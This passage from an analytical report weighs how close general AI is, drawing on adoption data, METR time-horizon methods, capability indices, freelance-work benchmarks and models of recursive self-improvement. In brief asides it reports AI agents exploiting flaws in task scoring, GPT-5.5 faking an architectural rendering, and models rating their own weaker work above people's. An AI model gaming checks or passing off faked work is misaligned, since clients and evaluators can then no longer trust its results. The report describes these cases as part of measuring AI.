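The first limit matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas had the most trouble catching on in the fields that publish the most papers. But they say their conclusion would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the other stages would still take time.

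"AI as Normal Technology" compares chess with driving to show why applications lag behind methods. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing games did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data for the next version. But crashes do harm, so developers could expand each round only a little, and the process took more than two decades.

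Hospitals have learned to be careful too. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already suspected the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour for purposes such as criminal sentencing and insurance. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

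The last stage is the least predictable, because no single user can complete it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

### How capabilities can race ahead of their effects

Someone who holds this view can accept almost any forecast of technical progress. Narayanan's main example is software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. The second part was perhaps a third of the work. If AI eliminated it entirely, the job would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers would be at most 1.5 times as fast, however good the coding model. The eightfold rise in code shipped per engineer at Anthropic is therefore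 compatible with a much smaller rise in finished, useful software.

The arithmetic works only while people do the other two-thirds. Narayanan thinks AI isn't yet shrinking those parts, partly because it isn't reliable enough. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could give it those tasks without checking the results. Or it might fail unpredictably on three in ten attempts at any task, so someone would have to check all its work. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between these cases. When Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

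Medicine has a bottleneck that more reliable AI would not remove. Narayanan estimates that clinical trials take 10 to 15 years, often with thousands of patients. At that pace, a drug designed by AI in 2027 would reach the public between 2037 and 2042, however good the design. But this limit is partly a choice. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask whether computer simulation and changes to regulation could make drug testing faster, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks. The forecast of "decades" therefore depends on institutions, and successful reform would shorten it.

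Narayanan agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving, as people gradually remove the obstacles to using them. By the same reasoning, nobody should become more or less sympathetic to the thesis because a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it means that news from the laboratories can hardly ever count against the thesis, and that only evidence about how people use AI can.

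### Why they decline to date superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor told the AI 2027 forecasters, who had asked what the world would look like in 2027, that it would look much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a scenario because they think the outcome depends on what people, companies and governments decide. They think a dated scenario is meaningful only to someone who already believes that the technology determines the outcome.

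They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In their view, human abilities depend mostly on knowledge and tools, so a person today is already "superintelligent" compared with an ancestor who had neither. They see AI as another such tool, and they think the right comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. Each improvement in AI helps both sides, and in some tasks neither has much room to improve. For example, nobody will ever predict the exact weather a year ahead. So they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI that only matched the best teams would not refute this prediction.

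Chess shows how the comparison could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If law or engineering became like chess, the people in "people with AI" would add almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to become like this, since few depend on fast calculation. Someone who expects AI to gain better judgement as well as greater speed has no reason to agree.

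Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan considered it achievable in the laboratory, though he denied that humanlike AI, an economic transformation or superintelligence would follow automatically. He now defends the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. The two had already written that their thesis might be wrong, that self-improving AI would make this more likely, and that if it was wrong, it would probably be wrong as a whole. This is a large concession, given that several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

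### Responsible scepticism, and the economists

Williams attributes three claims to believers in imminent superintelligence: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. His "responsible" sceptic accepts the direction of each claim but not its speed and scale, and expects slower self-improvement, patchier and less powerful superintelligence, and a more gradual transformation.

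Williams reasonably begins his case with prior probability. If the three claims are all true, the largest and fastest change in human history will happen within a few years, and predictions like that nearly always fail. However, he knows of no decisive argument for scepticism, and he thinks the chance that the believers are right should weigh heavily in public decisions.

Default scepticism has a mixed record so far. It did badly on capabilities, as Todd found that nearly everyone had been too cautious, but he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 shows the same split. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo conceded to one of them that its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction.

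Williams also links to the economist Tyler Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a blog post from February 2025. Cowen argues that industries with slow productivity growth tend to become a larger share of the economy, and that many of them, such as those that governments run or subsidise, will be slow to use AI well. He adds that the more AI speeds up one step, the more the remaining human steps matter. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approvals would still limit how many drugs patients got.

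Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once machines do a task cheaply, its market value falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. A definition of AGI based on "economically valuable work", like the one in OpenAI's charter, therefore sets a standard that rises as AI improves. The expert panel's fixed 2025 standard avoids this problem.

### What the adoption figures show

Proponents of this view most often cite the electric motor as a precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Steam-powered factories had arranged their machines around the shafts that carried power from a central engine, and owners who electrified without changing much else gained little. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines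 and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

This supports the claim that organisations are slow to change. It is weaker evidence about how slowly they will adopt AI, because electrification also required new buildings and equipment, whereas an AI company can send a new model to every customer in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant availability has probably made AI spread slightly faster, but they insist that people can have access to AI without using it.

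| Measure | Result | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | – |
| Share of US work hours using it, August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | – |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 5.7% | 4% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, July 2026 | $100 billion | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, September 2026 | About $65 billion | $38 billion for the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) |

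The first two rows come from one survey, in which AI was spreading faster or more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure. Two in five adults had tried generative AI within two years of its arrival, compared with one in five for personal computers within three years. But a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did, and most people who tried AI seldom used it, so it accounted for a tiny share of working time.

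The 5.7% figure is also evidence for both slow and fast adoption. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, AI played no part in more than 94% of work tasks, and helping with a task is not the same as taking it over. But the figure is higher than forecast and well above the top of the 2024 range, though hours and tasks aren't strictly comparable. AI would be helping with half of all work tasks by early 2032 if the share doubled every two years, or by early 2029 if it doubled every year. Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027 implies a pace between the two. Growth usually slows as a technology reaches reluctant users, so these dates are probably too early, but growth would have to slow a great deal for the lag to be 40 years.

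AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against slow spread, because customers don't usually pay for something they never use. It passed the level superforecasters had predicted about five months ahead of schedule, and Anthropic earned well over 50% more than projected in a scenario that critics had dismissed as extreme. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and the sums are small next to a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year. They may also reflect intense use in a few occupations, since programmers have taken up AI agents especially fast. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026), and thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century.

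Future revenue will test the thesis better than current revenue does. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled each year, well below the growth rate the AI Futures forecasters estimate for Anthropic, it would pass $10 trillion in a little over four years. That would be very hard to reconcile with gradual change over decades, so the thesis probably requires growth to slow sharply before then.

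### Whether AI could do its own spreading

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, disputes six theses, starting with the claim that AI will spread slowly. An obvious objection to that claim is that earlier technologies could not do their own engineering. When factories adopted electric motors, people had to work out the new floor layout by trial and error, one industry at a time. An AI agent as good as a capable engineer could study a company's systems, connect itself to them, write the instructions and train the staff, in thousands of companies at once. OpenAI now sends engineers to do this kind of work for customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Agents that learned to do it might turn one of the slowest stages of adoption into one of the fastest.

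Software has already removed one barrier in this way. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. GPT-5 then began switching to reasoning automatically, and the use of reasoning rose without users having to learn to select it.

The blogger theahura (2026) makes an extreme version of the objection in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that if AI can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs, no human step remains to slow it down. If AI lacks a skill, developers can pay people to be recorded doing the task and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan expects that some work will always be left for people. In a comment on Anthropic's figures for its own automation, he predicts that AI will take any task that people understand well enough to specify, while humans keep the hard-to-formalise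 work between those tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

Agents that can install themselves would speed up adoption most in its early stages, where the obstacles are habit, training and awkward software. They would help much less where adoption depends on permission. An agent cannot authorise itself to read patients' records or appear in court, and a hospital that distrusts it won't let it reorganise the wards. New firms built around AI could take customers from slower rivals, but not where the law reserves the work for licensed humans. AI could therefore take a few years to spread through software and marketing, but several decades to spread through medicine and law.

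AI research needs hardly any outside adopters, because the company that builds a model can use it the same day without waiting for a regulator's approval or persuading a customer. Patel concedes that information technology is only about 1% of the economy and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of that. He argues that this is enough because advances in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images and much else. He expects AI that is good at AI research to compress all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. Narayanan could accept that and still deny that hospitals would change any sooner. Patel's argument counts against Narayanan's thesis only if the resulting systems are also good enough, and trusted enough, to overcome the later obstacles to adoption.

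Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say their argument about diffusion applies to jobs but not to attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about attacks depends instead on whether defenders can use the same tools and how well schools, hospitals and power grids prepare.

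## How well benchmarks and task tests measure the remaining distance

People who hold these four views interpret the same test scores differently. AI has improved fastest on tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. General AI may be close if those gains carry over to work whose quality only an experienced person can judge. Otherwise, models could keep getting record test scores for years without being able to replace an accountant.

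### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and staff look for successes the agent got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

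METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%.

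If k is 1, doubling a task's length halves an agent's odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours then has odds of 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. On the same curve, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks of less than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But an employer who can't check every piece of work may care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% or 80% horizon.

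The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't measure whether failures are predictable, which Narayanan considers very important for employers. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

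### The latest horizons

The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth since 2024 has been faster. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months early in 2026, but predicted a return to a slower pace. METR's update of 20 November puts it at about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at a 50% success rate.

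A rough check gives a similar pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Reaching 40 hours by September, when Astra came out, takes 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months.

The horizons themselves are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

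METR has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. At the start of 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote the November update, describe AI's research abilities as getting harder to measure, partly for this reason and partly because much of AI research has no answer that software can check. Their co-author Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

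An outside analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons were less stable, and would all change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

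In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the way METR measures difficulty. This can't explain the growth since then, because the best models' 50% horizons have all been well above half an hour.

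### Extrapolating to a month and a year

The 80% horizon is a better guide to useful work than the 50% horizon. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Reaching a horizon of T hours from there would take log₂(T / 3.1) doublings. That is about 5.8 doublings for a working month of 167 hours and about 9.3 for a working year of 2,000 hours.

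| Doubling time | One work-month at 80% | One work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 21 months (early 2028) | 34 months (early 2029) |
| 4 months | 23 months (April 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) |
| 7 months | 40 months (September 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

The dates depend most on the doubling time. If the starting horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the dates would move by about five months at the four-month pace. The required success rate matters somewhat more than that error. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in the spring of 2027 and a year in the spring of 2028, nine or ten months before the 80% horizon does.

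None of these is a date for AGI. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. It times people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a freelancer, not for an experienced employee. The tasks are also much tidier than most work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields, so a model could have a horizon of a month in software and an hour in another field.

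A more basic difficulty is that jobs differ in what they require. Debugging a complicated system is one long task, since each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier work. A pharmacist's day consists mostly of short tasks, where reliability matters far more than length. The length of task a model can complete at a single success rate therefore can't measure how close it is to doing both jobs.

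### Shorter horizons inside the companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on work from their own staff, and these data imply far shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from benchmark scores that the best models at the start of September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning they would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. His central estimates for the companies' internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long. When he matched the models more closely, the ratios were 33 and 41.

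Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. An OpenAI engineer knows the company's code, so a job that takes the engineer 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could have completed 15% of them, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, even if every task were short. These complications make the exact ratios doubtful, but they are also part of ordinary work, and Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what a company can safely hand over to an agent.

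Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, which is more damaging to early forecasts than a constant gap. A constant ratio of 133 would put real work about seven doublings behind the benchmarks. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of 28 months, which wouldn't push the forecast beyond this decade. If the slower growth continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company can't show whether it will, especially as staff may hand over harder tasks when models improve.

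### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's tasks cover only a few fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a wider range of benchmarks using a curve much like METR's, but with an estimated difficulty for each benchmark in place of the time humans need for a task. Epoch AI estimates a single ability score for each model, together with the benchmark difficulties, by finding the values that best reproduce the published results. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, and doing well on a benchmark that has become easy raises a model's score very little.

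In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra first overall with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also led on the mathematics benchmarks alone, with 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* gave Fable 5.2 a record 174. It listed the previous high, Astra's, as 169 rather than 166, presumably because Epoch re-estimates earlier scores as new results come in. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

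The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five points between Astra and Fable 5.2 would have taken a little over four months, but they took about two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier speed-up in several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

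The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally* questions whether the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is real confirmation. Both rely on tests that people design with current models in mind, so a shared flaw could produce the same acceleration in each. The post also compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The ECI is useful for ranking models and noticing changes in the pace of progress. But no score on it corresponds to a competent accountant or a Nobel laureate, so it can't show how many points models still need to reach either level.

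### What the proofs of 2026 add

AI's most impressive results this year are mathematical proofs. In the autumn, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Patel reports hundreds of other important results. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with Claude.

That proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No one could read that much, but Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Most other work has no such check. A business plan of that length would be worthless because no one could tell whether it was any good.

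The Riemann hypothesis also can't be placed on METR's scale. No person had ever proved it, so nobody knows how long a person would need. There is no success rate either, because companies announce the famous problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they tried and failed to solve.

People may also still be setting the direction. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This makes the result weaker evidence about research without human judgement, though it suggests that the human contribution had become small by the end.

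### Tests of research judgement

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, so a design can evidently pass that bar without being useful. A year earlier, the highest rating it gave any model was "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

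Two studies of research judgement point in opposite directions. The first, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model at that date was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

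*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. A model that guessed would get 46 right on average, but about one time in 25 it would get at least 55, or 60%. The newer models may be no worse than the earlier one, whose higher score may be due to chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance, and nothing suggests that it is shrinking.

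Both results can be right, because the tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, a model runs an experiment, sees the outcome and tries again, and the researchers can measure how much computing power it used. In TASTE, it has to recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it, and the only standard is expert opinion. Research needs both skills. An AI company could rely mostly on trial and error when experiments are small and cheap, but it needs to judge ideas in advance before committing thousands of chips to one large experiment. The experts could also be wrong about some of the proposals, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of good judgement.

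### Office and freelance work

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work cover a wider range of skills, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. A score of 100% means that Epoch could leave the task to AI. In November, Hong scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%, the same as October's best score, and Fable 5.2 at 82%. The two models are about level on the ECI, so this index, which is built from benchmarks, did not reflect the 17-point difference in how well they did real work.

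Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but not as well as an employee. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness because an agent that can't tell its work is worse has no reason to improve it.

These scores slightly understate AI's progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once AI can do it well, the average score could stay below 100% even as staff hand more of their work to AI.

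The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and web design. Human judges compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

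Some of that rise came from better software around the models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a setup with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. People still had to judge the work. For example, GPT-5.5 faked one architectural-style rendering, which an AI judge could have detected only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

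Two harder tests use office projects and professional workflows. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, in which models work from thousands of emails, messages and meeting transcripts. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports on Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Fable 5's score |
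|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Work a client would accept | 15.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from multi-week projects | Meeting every requirement | 3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hardest tier of over 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations | Completing the task | 0% |

All-or-nothing scores can stay very low for years and then rise quickly, so a score of 3% doesn't mean that AI has covered 3% of the distance. Suppose each task has 20 independent requirements. A model that meets each requirement 84% of the time will pass only 3% of tasks, but one that meets each 97% of the time will pass 54%. Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so the scores reported here are probably out of date.

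### Results that would show the gap closing

AI's progress on tasks with a reliable automatic check shows no sign of slowing, and it would be rash to predict that a given well-defined technical problem will remain beyond AI's abilities for long. AI is much weaker at open-ended work, but it has also improved on most of the open-ended tests that researchers have repeated. The evidence fits open-ended work lagging checkable tasks by a few years about as well as it fits a widening gap between them, because most of these tests have results from only two or three dates.

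The freelance test could help tell these apart. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the odds that the best agent would produce acceptable work rose about sevenfold. At that pace, agents would succeed on half the projects by early 2027 and on 90% by that autumn. Two data points can't support a reliable forecast, particularly when the software changed between them. But if the next few models still succeed on about 20% of projects, the view that AI's technical gains carry over to ordinary work will be much harder to defend.

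For AI research, the most informative result would be a model that reliably picks the better proposal before anyone has run the experiment. A score of 77% on a larger version of TASTE, with new proposals and later experiments showing which worked, would be strong evidence. So would METR's staff routinely using tests designed by AI. For ordinary office work, strong evidence would be an employer such as Epoch accepting most of a model's output without revision, on tasks the developer had not trained it to do. The internal horizons at OpenAI and Google would also have to grow at least as fast as METR's. Another famous proof would add much less, since few people now doubt that AI can find one.

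## Whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress sharply

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soonest depend on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Anthropic reserves the term for the end of that process, when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". A weaker loop already exists, because AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Forecasters disagree about whether this loop is, or soon will be, strong enough to keep progress accelerating without ever more people and chips.

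### More researchers against harder problems

Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into new ideas, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. This rate rises with more research labour but falls as the software improves, because the easy ideas have already been found.

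If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that needs half as much computation lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. E therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates by itself if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this as r > 1, where r is λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, twice the effort makes the software four times as good, which lets the company run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, twice the effort lets it run only 1.4 times as many, and each round of improvement is weaker than the one before.

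The size of r affects the speed as well as the direction. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes six months, the equation gives these times:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.9 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 5.2 months | 2 years 11 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 1 year 11 months |

If r is 0.75, there is no explosion, but software would still become a thousand times better in a decade with no new chips. If r is 1.5, there is an explosion, but it takes about three years, and after two years the software would be only about four times better than with an r of 0.75. The equation can't hold forever, because any r above 1 eventually gives infinitely good software.

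No company has AI doing all of its research, so nobody has measured r under those conditions. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. Values in that range imply anything from a marked slowdown to a very fast explosion. Such estimates come from a period when companies added staff, chips and data at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Outsiders also have to guess how much effort secretive companies put in. The value of r could also fall as software approaches the limits of efficiency.

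The equation also leaves out tasks that AI can't do. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of its AI, but extra copies don't help with those tasks. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI must also take over the tasks that only people can do, and fast enough that they don't hold up everything else. Progress explodes only if the weaker of the two effects, growth in copies or growth in the tasks AI can do, outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Language models have a poor record of judging research proposals in advance, so that task could slow progress however many copies a company runs.

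### Waiting for the chips

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of research work tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, 8 for the faster work and 20 for the rest, so it finishes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a fivefold speedup at most. Much of the unchanged part is likely to be experiments, because writing the code for a training run faster doesn't shorten the time the run needs on the available chips.

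Companies can work within that limit by running smaller experiments or choosing them better. The TasteVal results suggest that models already get more out of a given amount of computing power than experts do, at least on small tasks. Whether progress speeds up sharply depends on how far extra research labour can replace extra computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if the two are gross complements, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other, self-improvement will "fizzle" as computing power runs short. The paper analysed data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 using two reasonable methods and got opposite answers. In the simpler analysis, labour could replace computing power fairly easily, but it could not when the analysis allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

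### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Direct measurement matters more because the theory is so unsettled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look outsiders have had at how AI speeds up AI research inside a leading company. The work took the equivalent of two or three full-time evaluators eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

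The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9x |
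| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range mostly by changing its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement.

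Results from the unreleased models make a lasting speed-up more likely. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. That argument is much harder to make when the internal models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. However, Anthropic progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it is. The figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A simpler possibility is that the competitors have sped up less.

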